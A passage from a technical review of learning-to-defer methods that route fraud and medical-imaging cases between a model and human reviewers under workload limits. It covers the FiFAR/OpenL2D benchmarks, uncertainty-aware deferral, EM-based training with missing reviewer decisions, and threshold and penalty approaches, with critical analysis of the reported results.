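Even FiFAR's lower deferral rate, 20%, is well above the typical arrangement that Leitão and colleagues described, in which people review about 5% of cases. At 20%, random assignment already achieves about 98% of the saving it achieves at 50%, so most of the benefit must come from deferring the first 20% of cases. The published settings don't show where in that range the benefit arises, or which method would be best for a team that can review only 5% of applications, when choosing the right cases matters most.

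As in the DeCCaF test, the number of scenarios overstates the amount of independent evidence, since all 300 draw on the same 50 analysts, fraud model and test month. The comparison between groups gives some idea of how much other analysts could change the results, because replacing a standard team with an unfair one reversed the ranking of random and joint assignment.

### Older applicants

The benchmark also measures predictive equality, which compares how often the system rejects honest applicants under 50 and honest applicants aged 50 or over. It is the lower rate divided by the higher, so 1 means equal treatment. A system that wrongly rejects 2% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones scores 0.33, which is also what the model alone scored.

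Adding reviewers at random made mixed teams slightly less fair, with scores of 0.29 or 0.30. Joint assignment scored 0.32 or 0.33 at the lower deferral rate and 0.36 or 0.37 at the higher one. Alves and colleagues conclude that their model had learned that analysts are more likely to reject honest older applicants, and that avoiding wrongful rejections therefore helped that group most. None of the methods was designed to improve fairness, so the improvement was a side effect of minimising cost. With model-agreeing analysts, joint assignment was less fair than random assignment, scoring 0.34 to 0.36 compared with 0.37 to 0.39.

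A bank that chose its team and method by cost alone would have picked joint assignment with unfair analysts, which had the lowest cost in the published results, 682. Its predictive equality was 0.24, meaning honest older applicants were about four times as likely to be rejected as honest younger ones. Random assignment with the same team scored 0.20, so joint assignment reduced the disparity a little, but the disparity was still worse than the model's own.

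The ratio leaves out the number of people affected. Rates of 1% and 3% give the same score as rates of 10% and 30%, although the second system turns away ten times as many honest applicants. The simulation may also exaggerate bias. In the error formula, a higher value of a feature always pushes an analyst's decisions in the same direction, so a large weight on any feature correlated with age can make an analyst harsher on older people. Alves and colleagues therefore recommend checking the fairness of each simulated analyst.

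### OpenL2D and the current version

Alves and colleagues considered the main limitation of their 2023 benchmark to be its lack of an established learning-to-defer method, since they had found none that handled individual workload limits. They addressed this in a revision published in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2025. *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, introduced OpenL2D, a program that generates synthetic reviewers and workload limits for any tabular dataset, and used it to rebuild FiFAR. The page for the 2023 data now directs users to the new version.

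| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with analysts' decisions | 1 million applications | 30,000 alerts |
| Synthetic analysts | 50 | 50 |
| Scenarios | 300 for testing | 25 for training, 5 for testing |
| Methods compared | random, in-order and joint assignment | one-vs-all and DeCCaF |

The current benchmark's main result is that the ranking of methods varies significantly with which reviewers are available. The 2023 experiments already showed this for simpler methods, and the revision shows it for established ones too. The 2023 costs don't apply to the new version, because its analysts review the applications most likely to be fraudulent, which the earlier system rejected without review. The new version's five sets of test limits also can't cover the sixteen combinations of batch size, deferral rate, absence and workload reported for mixed teams in 2023.

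Alves and colleagues also found that the new analysts are about as consistent as real experts and agree with one another about as often. This is evidence that their decisions are realistic overall, but an assignment method depends on which reviewer is better on which case. Two simulated teams could have the same rate of agreement among their members and still differ in how predictable each member's strengths are.

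The code that Feedzai released under the paper's title lets the user set an average weight for every feature in each group of reviewers, how much individual weights vary around it, and the range of misclassification costs. In the example settings for FiFAR, sixteen of the thirty features have an average weight of zero, and individual weights vary only narrowly around the shared averages. The target average misclassification cost is 0.035 per alert, with a maximum of 0.046 for any reviewer. Reviewers with similar weights make similar errors, which should favour a method like DeCCaF that learns from the whole team's records. If the weights varied more widely, a different method might perform best.

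Users can also adjust the workload limits by setting the batch size, the deferral rate, the number of reviewers present and whether the same people are present in every batch. With these controls, researchers could run the missing tests at deferral rates of 5% or less without writing a new simulator. Users can require all the cases in a batch to come from the same day, but not with the bank account data, which record only the month.

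Both the applications and the analysts in FiFAR are artificial, although Feedzai (2025) described the 30,000 alerts as "real-world financial cases" in its press release. FiFAR is therefore evidence about how methods behave under stated assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that a case can wait indefinitely within its batch. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, point out that FiFAR and OpenL2D limit analysts' capacity per batch but set no deadline for a decision. An analyst with 20 slots can therefore fill them at any time. On the Brazilian system, however, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, so an analyst who is free in the afternoon can't review a transfer that arrived in the morning.

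## Reserving review capacity for unfamiliar cases

The estimates that DeCCaF learns from past cases become less reliable when fraudsters change tactics and some new cases resemble no past ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a master's thesis supported by Feedzai, Pearson (2024) extends DeCCaF's assignment program to such cases with two methods. In a journal paper of the same title, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral policies based on how uncertain its estimates are.

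### Why the estimates fail

Minimising log-loss produces good probabilities for the kinds of case in the training data. It doesn't penalise bad probabilities for other kinds of case, so a classifier can give a 95% probability for an application unlike any in that data. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, treat an income ten times the highest in the training data the same as that highest income.

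A predicted probability of 0.5 can also mean two things. Half of all similar past cases may have been fraudulent, in which case more data wouldn't help (aleatoric uncertainty), or there may have been no similar cases (epistemic uncertainty).

Pearson randomly altered the features of some fraud alerts to measure how much the classifier's performance would drop. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.68 on unaltered alerts to 0.50, no better than guessing, on the most heavily altered ones. Its expected calibration error rose from 5.6% to 36.2%.

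### Shrinking confidence where data are sparse

The first method, density-softmax, comes from earlier work by Bui and Liu. A neural network condenses each alert into 50 numbers. A second network, RealNVP, then learns a reversible transformation f that spreads the training alerts into a bell-shaped cloud, whose density is easy to calculate. The density at the original point x follows from

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det Df(x)|,

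where p_Z is the density of the bell-shaped cloud and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Pearson rescales the result to a score d, which is close to 1 among the training data and close to 0 far away from them.

If g is the classifier's log-odds of fraud, the adjusted fraud probability is σ(d · g), which approaches 0.5 as d approaches 0. For reviewers, Pearson argues that 0.5 is too pessimistic, because people can draw on knowledge that isn't in the data. Their estimates move towards their past average instead:

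σ(d · gⱼ + (1 − d) · σ⁻¹(aⱼ)),

where gⱼ is the estimated log-odds that reviewer j is right and aⱼ is that reviewer's average accuracy in the records.

Suppose an alert has d = 0.1. Before the adjustment, the classifier was 95% sure of its answer, and Ana had an estimated 90% chance of being right, compared with her past average of 75%. The adjustment lowers the classifier's figure to 57% and Ana's to 77%, so the alert now goes to Ana if she has time. The adjustment never changes the classifier's answer, because multiplying g by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

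Each reviewer has a separate density model, trained on that reviewer's own records, so a large payment can be familiar for Ana but unfamiliar for Ben. This suits firms that route cases by type.

As the thesis prints it, the average aⱼ counts every decision equally, which is a flaw because the rest of the system weights errors by cost. With λ = 0.056, the value in the thesis, and alerts of which 12% are fraudulent, a reviewer who misses 10% of frauds and wrongly rejects 57% of honest applicants costs about the same as one who misses 30% and wrongly rejects 8%. But the first is right 49% of the time and the second 89%, so unfamiliar cases would go to the second, more lenient reviewer with almost no reduction in cost.

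### Setting aside cases that fit neither class

The second method decides which cases the estimates should apply to, without changing the estimates themselves. It uses conformal prediction, a technique for setting thresholds with a known error rate. Pearson estimates one density for fraudulent alerts and another for legitimate ones from months four to six of the data, then uses month seven to set a threshold for each. For a chosen level ε, Pearson sets the fraud threshold so that a share 1 − ε of that month's frauds have a fraud density at or above it, and sets the legitimate threshold the same way.

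A new alert can reach both thresholds, one or neither. An alert that reaches neither has an empty prediction set, so it resembles neither past fraud nor past legitimate activity. With ε at 0.02, at most about 2% of alerts should have empty sets if nothing has changed since month seven. A rate of 15% would mean that the data have shifted.

Conformal prediction has other uses in deferral. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies it to the rejector, so that the rejector's output can indicate uncertainty about whether to defer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses it to choose among several experts without training a deferral system.

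### How unfamiliar cases enter the assignment program

Density-softmax requires adjusting the probabilities in the program's table but not the program itself. Pearson's version corrects the two errors in DeCCaF's program as printed but still omits the cost weight w.

The conformal method changes the program in three ways:

- A case with an empty prediction set must go to a person, and each reviewer's past average replaces the estimate for that case.
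- For all other cases, the program divides the estimates by a number r, which is large if the case looks like part of a shift in the data.
- The program chooses ε along with the assignments, separately for each batch.

To calculate r for a case, Pearson finds the smallest ε at which the case's set becomes empty. The ratio r is the share of the batch with empty sets at that level, divided by the share expected from the level just below. For example, if no sets are empty at ε = 0 and 20% are empty at ε = 0.02, where 2% were expected, r is 10 for those cases. If they were treated as familiar, their estimates would count for only a tenth. If another 1.6% of the batch has empty sets at ε = 0.04, as expected, r is 1 for these additional cases and their estimates count in full.

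Workload limits restrict how many cases the program can set aside, since each one takes up a reviewer's slot. In the high-noise test, where Pearson had altered 20% of the alerts, the program set aside 7.5% of all alerts when people could review 10%, and about 17% when they could review half. When slots are scarce, they go to the most unusual cases, which are not necessarily the ones where a review saves the most.

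### The test on altered alerts

Pearson used the same fraud data and reviewer error formula as DeCCaF's test, but randomly changed 20% of the alerts in each version of the test month. Three versions changed every feature, with low, medium or high noise. Two others changed only the numerical features or only the categorical features. High noise shifted each numerical feature by random amounts whose standard deviation was twice the feature's usual one, and gave each categorical feature a 50% chance of switching to another value.

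Teams had one to five reviewers from a pool of 15 and reviewed between 10% and 50% of alerts, with the work split evenly. Depending on the setting, each reviewer had decided all, a fifth, a twentieth or a fortieth of the training cases. Combined with the five kinds of noise, these settings make 500 scenarios.

The standard learning-to-defer baseline is the one-vs-all method. Rejection learning sends alerts with empty prediction sets to randomly chosen reviewers and leaves the rest to the classifier. DeCCaF's shared model of the reviewers is not among the baselines.

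The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts when there are five reviewers, 40% of alerts are deferred, and each reviewer has records for a fifth of the training cases.

| Noise | Conformal | Density-softmax | Standard learning to defer | Rejection learning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
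| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, the conformal method had an 18% lower cost than standard learning to defer, a gap far larger than the variation between the five runs. Under numerical noise, the results of the two new methods and standard learning to defer were too close to tell apart.

The baseline results also give some support for switching policies. In 72 scenarios with milder noise and a deferral rate of 40% or 50%, standard learning to defer beat rejection learning 94% of the time. Under medium and high noise, rejection learning did better 78% of the time.

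### A missing baseline

At λ = 0.056, rejecting every alert costs at most 5.6 per 100 alerts, however noisy the features are. Under high noise, standard learning to defer, rejection learning and random assignment all cost more than that. If 16% of the test alerts were fraudulent, as in DeCCaF's test, rejecting everything would cost about 4.7, less than any figure in the table. The thesis omits this baseline, although DeCCaF's test included it.

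The default value of 0.5 in density-softmax is part of the problem. With 16% fraud, fraudulent alerts carry about 77% of the cost weight, so a classifier with no information about an alert should output 0.77 and reject it. The classifier's calibration error on heavily altered alerts is consistent with this explanation. It was still 30.1% after the density adjustment, roughly the gap between 0.5 and 0.77.

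Pearson proposes letting the classifier's probability of being correct fall to zero on unfamiliar cases, so that people always have priority there. Moving the classifier's fraud estimate towards the average for all alerts seems better founded, since the method already treats reviewers that way. But this would weaken the case for reserving reviewers' time. Pearson set the simulated reviewers to cost about 0.04 per alert on average, so reviewing a typical unfamiliar alert would save less than 0.01 of a missed fraud compared with rejecting it automatically. A bank might still want people to decide such cases so that someone can explain and answer for the decisions.

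### More reviews and more reviewers

These are the costs per 100 alerts under high noise when every reviewer had decided every training case.

| Deferral rate | Conformal, 1 reviewer | Conformal, 5 reviewers | Density-softmax, 1 reviewer | Density-softmax, 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.30 | 5.25 | 6.11 | 5.98 |
| 30% | 5.01 | 4.97 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
| 40% | 4.88 | 4.57 | 5.74 | 5.34 |
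| 50% | 4.81 | 4.37 | 5.51 | 5.18 |

Five reviewers handle the same total number of alerts as one, so a larger team gives the system more reviewers to choose from but doesn't increase review capacity. At a deferral rate of 20%, most review slots go to altered alerts, for which the system knows only each reviewer's average performance, so choosing among reviewers helps little. At higher rates, reviewers also get familiar alerts, which the system can match to their strengths.

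This advantage depends heavily on how complete the records are. With the conformal method, a 50% deferral rate and complete records, the average cost across the five kinds of noise was 0.36 lower with five reviewers than with one. When each reviewer had decided only a fifth of the training cases, the difference was 0.06. Part of the change came from the single reviewer's results, which oddly improved with less data.

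The conformal method does better under high noise because it never lets the classifier decide an alert whose prediction set is empty. Density-softmax assigns the classifier a 50% chance of being right on such an alert. If Ana is right 77% of the time on average, her estimated advantage on that alert is 27 points. Her advantage is 30 points on a familiar alert where she has a 90% chance of being right and the classifier has a 60% chance, so the method gives her last slot to the familiar alert. That would be the right choice if the classifier really were right half the time on unfamiliar alerts.

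Modelling the reviewers helped less when their time was short. With a 20% deferral rate and five reviewers, each with records for a fifth of the cases, rejection learning had a slightly lower cost than the conformal method under numerical and medium noise (5.73 versus 5.81 under medium noise). Its cost was higher in the other three versions.

Some of the gain over standard learning to defer is probably unrelated to unfamiliar cases. Under categorical noise, with complete records and a 40% deferral rate, the conformal method set aside 1.4% of alerts, and its cost was 0.30 lower per 100 alerts. If setting cases aside explained the whole gain, it would have to reduce cost by the equivalent of 0.21 missed frauds for each alert set aside, but only about one alert in six is fraudulent.

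Unused capacity is a more likely source. With one reviewer, complete records and categorical noise, the baseline's cost was 5.18 at all three deferral rates (30%, 40% and 50%), while density-softmax's cost fell from 5.09 to 4.78. The baseline may have stopped sending alerts to the reviewer once the classifier's estimate was higher, leaving empty slots that the new methods filled. If so, the comparison partly measures how many alerts people reviewed.

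The results for random assignment with one reviewer are also odd. Its cost should fall steadily as the deferral rate rises, but under medium noise it fell by 0.24 between 20% and 40% and then by 0.66 between 40% and 50%. At 50%, it beat both new methods in three settings by small margins.

### Reviewers who see through the noise

The simulated reviewers' decisions start from an alert's true label, which noise doesn't change. Completely scrambling the features, which reduced the classifier to guessing, therefore wouldn't do the same to a reviewer. The thesis doesn't specify whether the reviewers' error probabilities came from the original or the altered features. If they came from the original features, the reviewers were as accurate on altered alerts as on any others.

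Pearson acknowledges that noise hurts the classifier more than the reviewers, and that the fall in cost with more deferral "stems from how our experiments are set up". The test does show that the conformal method can find heavily altered alerts and assign them to reviewers within the workload limits, but it assumes that reviewers will decide those alerts well.

Real analysts would see the same scrambled employment status and income as the model. They might call the applicant to check, or the scrambled values might reduce their accuracy as much as the model's. Simulating reviewers who lose some accuracy on altered alerts would show how large that loss can be before reserving their time for such alerts no longer helps.

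Random noise is also unusually easy to detect, because it produces odd combinations of features, which density models are good at spotting. Even so, under low noise at a 40% deferral rate, the conformal method set aside only about 3% of alerts when 20% had been altered. The adaptive fraudsters who concerned Leitão and colleagues will instead try to make their applications look like those a bank accepts. An application that succeeds has a high density score and a non-empty prediction set, so both methods would use the old estimates for it.

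## Setting workload shares in training or by adjusted thresholds

DeCCaF and Pearson's extensions enforce workload limits by solving an assignment program for each batch, so no case can be assigned until its batch is complete. Other methods build the limits into the deferral rule, either during training or by adjusting its thresholds afterwards. These methods can assign each case as it arrives, but they control each reviewer's share only on average.

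If nothing controls the workload shares, they can depend heavily on training details such as the choice of loss. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) trained deferral systems on photographs of house numbers with three different losses and no limit on deferral. Accuracy stayed between 95.8% and 96.1%, but the model classified 65% of the images itself under one loss, 79% under another and 27% under the third.

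### Missing decisions as hidden variables

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) sets the workload shares during training and can learn from records that lack some reviewers' answers. For each case, its rejector outputs a probability of selecting each decision-maker, including the classifier. The method treats the true label of a past case as the answer of whichever decision-maker the rejector selected. The records don't show who that was, or what the reviewers who never saw the case would have answered. A separate neural network for each reviewer predicts the missing answers.

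Training uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are hidden. The E-step estimates the hidden quantities using the current networks. The M-step then trains the networks as though those estimates were data, and the two steps repeat. In the E-step, the probability that decision-maker j should take a case is proportional to

(rejector's probability for j) × (probability that j gives the true label).

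Suppose Ana labelled a tissue image correctly and Ben never saw it. The rejector gives each of them 50%, and Ben's network estimates a 60% chance that he would have been right. The E-step multiplies each person's rejector probability by their chance of being right, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for Ben. It then scales these products to sum to 100%, so Ana gets 62.5% and Ben 37.5%. It also raises the chance that Ben would have been right from 60% to 75%. The M-step trains the rejector towards the new percentages for Ana and Ben, and Ben's network towards the 75%. Nguyen and colleagues approximate these exact values by updating the two kinds of estimate in turn, ten times.

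The revision from 60% to 75% could make reviewers with short records look better than they are, because the method assumes that the true label came from one of the decision-makers, which pulls every missing answer towards the truth. Suppose Ben gets 60% of such images right, Ana's answers are all recorded and correct, and the rejector keeps giving each of them half. The exact version of the algorithm would converge to an estimate of about 80% for Ben if 70% of his decisions were missing, and about 66% if 30% were missing. DeCCaF avoids this problem because it trains only on recorded decisions.

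### Where the workload bounds enter

Nguyen and colleagues apply the workload bounds between the two steps. Let qᵢⱼ be the E-step's probability that decision-maker j should take case i. The method replaces these with the closest set of probabilities q̃ᵢⱼ whose average for each decision-maker lies between a lower and an upper bound. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution has a simple form:

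q̃ᵢⱼ is proportional to qᵢⱼ · exp(−aⱼ).

The number aⱼ is the same for every case. It is positive for a decision-maker who would otherwise get too many cases and negative for one who would get too few, so it works much like a shadow price.

For example, the E-step might give Ana 80% and Ben 20% on one case, and Ana 60% and Ben 40% on another, so their averages are 70% and 30%. To bring both averages to 50%, the method multiplies Ben's probabilities by about 2.45 and rescales each pair to sum to one. Ana then has 62% on the first case and 38% on the second. The M-step trains the rejector on these adjusted probabilities, so the rejector learns the shares and needs no further correction when it runs.

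The bounds apply to average probabilities, which can differ from actual workloads. If a rejector gives Ana 51% and Ben 49% on every case, the averages are almost equal, but a system that always picks the higher probability would send every case to Ana.

### Results with incomplete records

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on one set of ordinary photographs with simulated reviewers and three sets of medical or biological images with real ones:

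- CIFAR-100 photographs, with two simulated reviewers who each know half of the categories and get 50% of the others wrong;
- Chaoyang, 6,160 images of colon tissue that three pathologists labelled, with accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%;
- MiceBone, 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone, with eight annotators who are each right about 80% to 85% of the time;
- NIH chest X-rays, with one radiologist who is 99% accurate.

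The pathologists' accuracies are probably too high, because the majority vote of the same three people defines the correct label.

The researchers deleted some of the decisions at random and compared three ways of handling the missing data. The naive method selects only among decision-makers whose answer is available. The semi-supervised methods first train a model of each reviewer to fill in the missing decisions, then train the deferral system on the completed records. Each score below is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, which amounts to the average accuracy (in percent) as the model's share of cases goes from none to all.

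| Images | Reviewers | Decisions missing | Naive | Best semi-supervised | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 30% | 72.80 | 67.39 | 73.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 70% | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 30% | 87.48 | 86.90 | 90.50 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 70% | 87.09 | 87.11 | 88.41 |
| Chaoyang | 3 | 50% | 89.94 | 90.33 | 91.07 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 30% | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.48 |
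| MiceBone | 8 | 70% | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |
| NIH | 1 | 20% | 91.79 | 92.26 | 93.40 |

The new method scores highest in every row, but some of its leads are small compared with oddities in the results. On MiceBone, for example, deleting 30% of the decisions raised the score by almost four points, from 79.58 with complete records. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images.

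The area under the curve also doesn't show where the gains arise. On CIFAR-100, the method outperformed the others when people decided most of the images, but only matched them at higher coverage. A fraud team that reviews 5% of cases works at high coverage, where the method had no advantage. Its records would also be sparser. Even with 70% of decisions missing, each MiceBone image had an average of 2.4 decisions from eight annotators, while each case in DeCCaF's training data had one decision from a team of nine.

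### What equal shares cost

Nguyen and colleagues compared two systems with half of the pathologists' decisions missing. One fixed only the classifier's share of cases, and the other also divided the remaining cases equally among the pathologists. They argue for equal division partly for fairness, since a radiologist on a fixed salary gains nothing if greater accuracy brings more work.

| | Pathologist 1 (91%) | Pathologist 2 (87%) | Pathologist 3 (99%) | Classifier (82%) | System accuracy |
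|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathologists, no individual limits | 31.3% | 14.9% | – | 53.8% | 90.13% |
| Two pathologists, target 25% each | 24.9% | 20.4% | – | 54.7% | 89.69% |
| Three pathologists, no individual limits | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| Three pathologists, target 25% each | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy on these images as less than one percentage point, but with three pathologists it is 1.07 points. The error rate rises from 2.58% to 3.65%, or from about 55 mistakes to about 78 on the 2,139 test images. But on MiceBone, equal shares improved accuracy. Without them, the system relied on whichever annotator had done best in training, and that annotator did less well on the test images.

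The actual shares missed their targets by up to 4.7 percentage points. The largest miss was in the two-person test, where the classifier decided 54.7% of the images instead of 50%. The second pathologist in the two-person team received about 100 fewer images than planned, and the first pathologist in the three-person team received about 30 more than planned. A hospital could tolerate such misses over a month, but these bounds can't serve as a strict daily cap.

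Training enforces the workload shares within small random groups of cases, and the size of these groups also affects the results. For two pathologists with 30% of decisions missing, groups of 20 images gave an area of 87.6, while groups of 100 gave 90.5. In a small group, the cases that suit Ana may exceed her share, and the bounds then send some of them elsewhere.

### Turning a budget into a threshold

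*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) first estimates the relevant probabilities, then adjusts only the rule that turns them into decisions. It builds on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. A test should reject the null hypothesis when the data are more than k times as likely under the alternative as under the null. This detects real effects as often as possible for a fixed rate of false alarms, and that rate determines k.

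Their generalisation covers more than two options and more than one limit. The options for a case are the labels that the classifier could give, plus deferral. Let the vector ψ₀(x) list the value of each option, such as its probability of being correct. For each limit i, let ψᵢ(x) list how much each option uses up, and let δᵢ be the average amount allowed. Suppose the limits lie strictly inside the range that some rule could achieve. Then there are constants k₁, …, kₘ such that the best rule that uses up every limit exactly picks, for each case, the option with the largest entry in

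ψ₀(x) − k₁ψ₁(x) − … − kₘψₘ(x).

If none of the constants is negative, no rule that stays within the limits can do better.

For a limit on human intervention, ψ₁ is 0 for every label and 1 for deferral. The system therefore defers when

P(reviewer correct | x) − k > P(best label correct | x).

With k = 0, this is the rule for a reviewer with unlimited time. Suppose review would raise the probability of a correct decision by 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04 on four cases, and the reviewer can review only half of them. Setting k between 0.10 and 0.20 defers exactly the first two. The values can also be expected costs, in which case k is a cost too.

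Okati and colleagues had already derived a threshold for a budget alone. The newer result handles a budget together with other limits, such as a cap on the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. A budget does not change the classifier's labels, because k is subtracted only from the deferral option, but a fairness limit can, because the labels also affect the groups' rates.

When many cases tie, a threshold alone can't produce the right share. Suppose the reviewer is always right and the classifier is right half the time on every case. Any threshold k below 0.5 defers everything, and any k above 0.5 defers nothing. To use a 20% budget, the system must set k to 0.5 and defer a random fifth of the cases, which gives an error rate of 40%. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without randomising is NP-hard, because it amounts to packing whole groups of identical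 cases into the budget. DeCCaF's program avoids this difficulty because it can send one of two identical cases to a reviewer and leave the other to the model.

### From an average share to a daily cap

Charusaie and Samadi set k to the smallest value that meets the limit on validation data. They prove that any excess over the limit on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of validation cases, apart from an error due to imperfect probability estimates.

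This guarantee applies to the long-run share. With 4,000 cases a day and a 5% budget, a perfectly chosen k defers 200 cases a day on average. Even if the mix of cases never changes, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 14, so nearly half of all days would exceed 200. Aiming for 172 cases, or 4.3%, would keep the count within 200 on almost 99% of days but leave an average of 28 review slots empty. Assigning a whole day's batch at once can defer exactly 200 cases.

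The published method has one human reviewer, but the theorem also covers a team. Deferring to reviewer j becomes a separate option with its own limit and constant kⱼ, which is that reviewer's shadow price. When there are several constants, the published algorithm finds them by exhaustive search. This is impractical for a large team, because trying 20 values for each of nine reviewers means 512 billion combinations. If workloads are the only limits, a firm could instead solve DeCCaF's assignment program on past cases and use the resulting shadow prices as the constants.

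The paper's three experiments all test fairness limits, and none tests a limit on human intervention. One uses 1.6 million rows of US census survey data to predict income, with a simulated reviewer who is 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else. It limits how much the two groups' rates of correct positive and correct negative predictions can differ. On test data, the differences stayed within the limit, and loosening the limit raised accuracy. So a shift chosen on one sample can hold on another, at least when both come from the same population, but fraud data that change from month to month are a harder test.

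### Fees and coverage targets

A fixed fee per deferral produces the same kind of shift, but the firm chooses the fee and then finds out the workload. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) writes the cost of sending a case to reviewer j as

αⱼ × (1 if the reviewer is wrong, 0 otherwise) + βⱼ,

where βⱼ is the fee. With αⱼ = 1 and βⱼ = 0.05, the reviewer has to be at least five percentage points more likely than the model to be right. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) still describes an error plus a fee as a common choice. For setting the fee, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) offers only a rule of thumb, that a value close to the misclassification loss can balance accuracy against the amount of deferral.

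The fee is part of the training loss, so changing it requires retraining the model. Nguyen and colleagues found this approach unreliable, along with a related one that adds a penalty for missing a coverage target. On CIFAR-100, with a target of 20%, the model handled none of the images at a penalty weight of 1 and all of them at a weight of 50. Searching between these weights didn't help. This may be partly because review helps about equally on most cases, so a small change in how strongly the loss discourages review can move nearly all of them at once.

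Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, got a penalty to work by changing its weight as training proceeds. If ε is the minimum share for the model alone and ḡ is the rejector's average probability of choosing it, the penalty is a weight times

max(0, ε − ḡ)².

The weight grows during training, so the system first learns to classify well and then moves towards the target. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also uses penalties that adjust during training, and sets both a lower and an upper limit on human workload.

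The system in the Zhang paper can leave a case to the model, send it to one reviewer, or combine the model's prediction with one reviewer's answer. In the first version of the paper, which Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues released in 2024, the system's area under the curve on CIFAR-100 was 88.9, compared with 81.2 for the best rival. On Chaoyang with three pathologists, it led by only one point, 88.9 to 87.9. The rival methods were trained under the same coverage constraint, so the constraint doesn't explain the lead. Part of the lead comes from combining the model's prediction with a reviewer's answer, since removing that option lowered the area from 93.6 to 92.4 on a set of galaxy images.

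The constraint covers only the split between the model and people, so it doesn't limit any one person's workload. Zhang and colleagues see it as a strength that, on Chaoyang, their system selects the pathologist who is almost always right, but a hospital would then have to make sure that person had enough time. The highest minimum share they set for the model was 80%, which still allows people to take part in about a fifth of the decisions.

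Both this paper and Nguyen and colleagues' paper criticise the usual way of adjusting thresholds, which ranks the whole test set by the rejector's score and picks a cut-off. A system that must answer each case immediately can't rank all the cases first. The criticism doesn't apply to Charusaie and Samadi, who set k in advance on validation data. But Zhang and colleagues also found that their system performed differently at the same coverage depending on whether they had trained it for 20% or 60% before moving the threshold.

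That is consistent with the theorem, under which one set of probabilities serves every budget if they accurately estimate how likely each decision-maker is to be right. A rejector trained for 60% coverage instead outputs selection probabilities that already reflect that target, so shifting them may not give the best rule for 20%. A firm that expects its staffing to change therefore has a reason to estimate correctness separately, as DeCCaF does.

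### When a reviewer is away for a day

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day, Ana and Ben can take 100 each, and the model decides the rest. The system subtracts a penalty of 0.10 from Ana's probability of being right and 0.06 from Ben's. On one case, the model's probability of being right is 0.70, Ana's is 0.85 and Ben's is 0.88. After the penalties, Ana has 0.75 and Ben has 0.82. Ben's score is the highest of the three, so he gets the case.

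On Tuesday Ben is ill. If the firm only removes him from the list, this case goes to Ana, whose score of 0.75 is still higher than the model's 0.70. If the same happens with 60 of his 100 cases, Ana ends up with 160 cases instead of 100. The firm has to raise the penalty subtracted from her scores until her workload is back to 100. With a penalty of 0.17, for example, her score on this case would be 0.68 and the model would keep it.

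| Method | What the firm must change |
|---|---|
| DeCCaF | One input: Ben's entry in the capacity matrix becomes 0 |
| Thresholds, as in Charusaie and Samadi, extended to a team | Remove Ben and recalculate Ana's threshold on recent cases |
| Fees in the training loss | Remove Ben and retrain the rejector with a higher fee for Ana |
| Bounds in training, as in Nguyen and colleagues | Retrain with bounds of 10% for Ana, 0% for Ben and 90% for the model |
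| Coverage target, as in Zhang and colleagues | Remove Ben's options and retrain for 90% coverage |

Retraining is slow for a change that lasts one day. Nguyen and colleagues' system took 12.8 GPU-hours to train on MiceBone with eight annotators, partly because each reviewer needs a separate network. Preparing a version for every combination of absences isn't realistic, since a team of nine can be short-staffed in 511 ways. A possible shortcut is to apply the adjustment used in training to the trained rejector's outputs on recent cases, with Ben's upper bound set to 0. This would give new multipliers within minutes, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it.

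If a stand-in replaces Ben, every method in the table also needs data on the stand-in. This would normally require retraining, but *Learning to Defer to a Population* avoids that by adapting to a small set of examples from the stand-in.

Thresholds and capacity inputs also can't correct for a change in Ben's accuracy while he is away. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system on reviewers whose availability and accuracy both drift, and penalizes each consultation. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns reviewers' strengths from the cases it assigns and holds each reviewer to a long-run share of cases.

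## Learning reviewers' strengths while keeping to long-run workload shares

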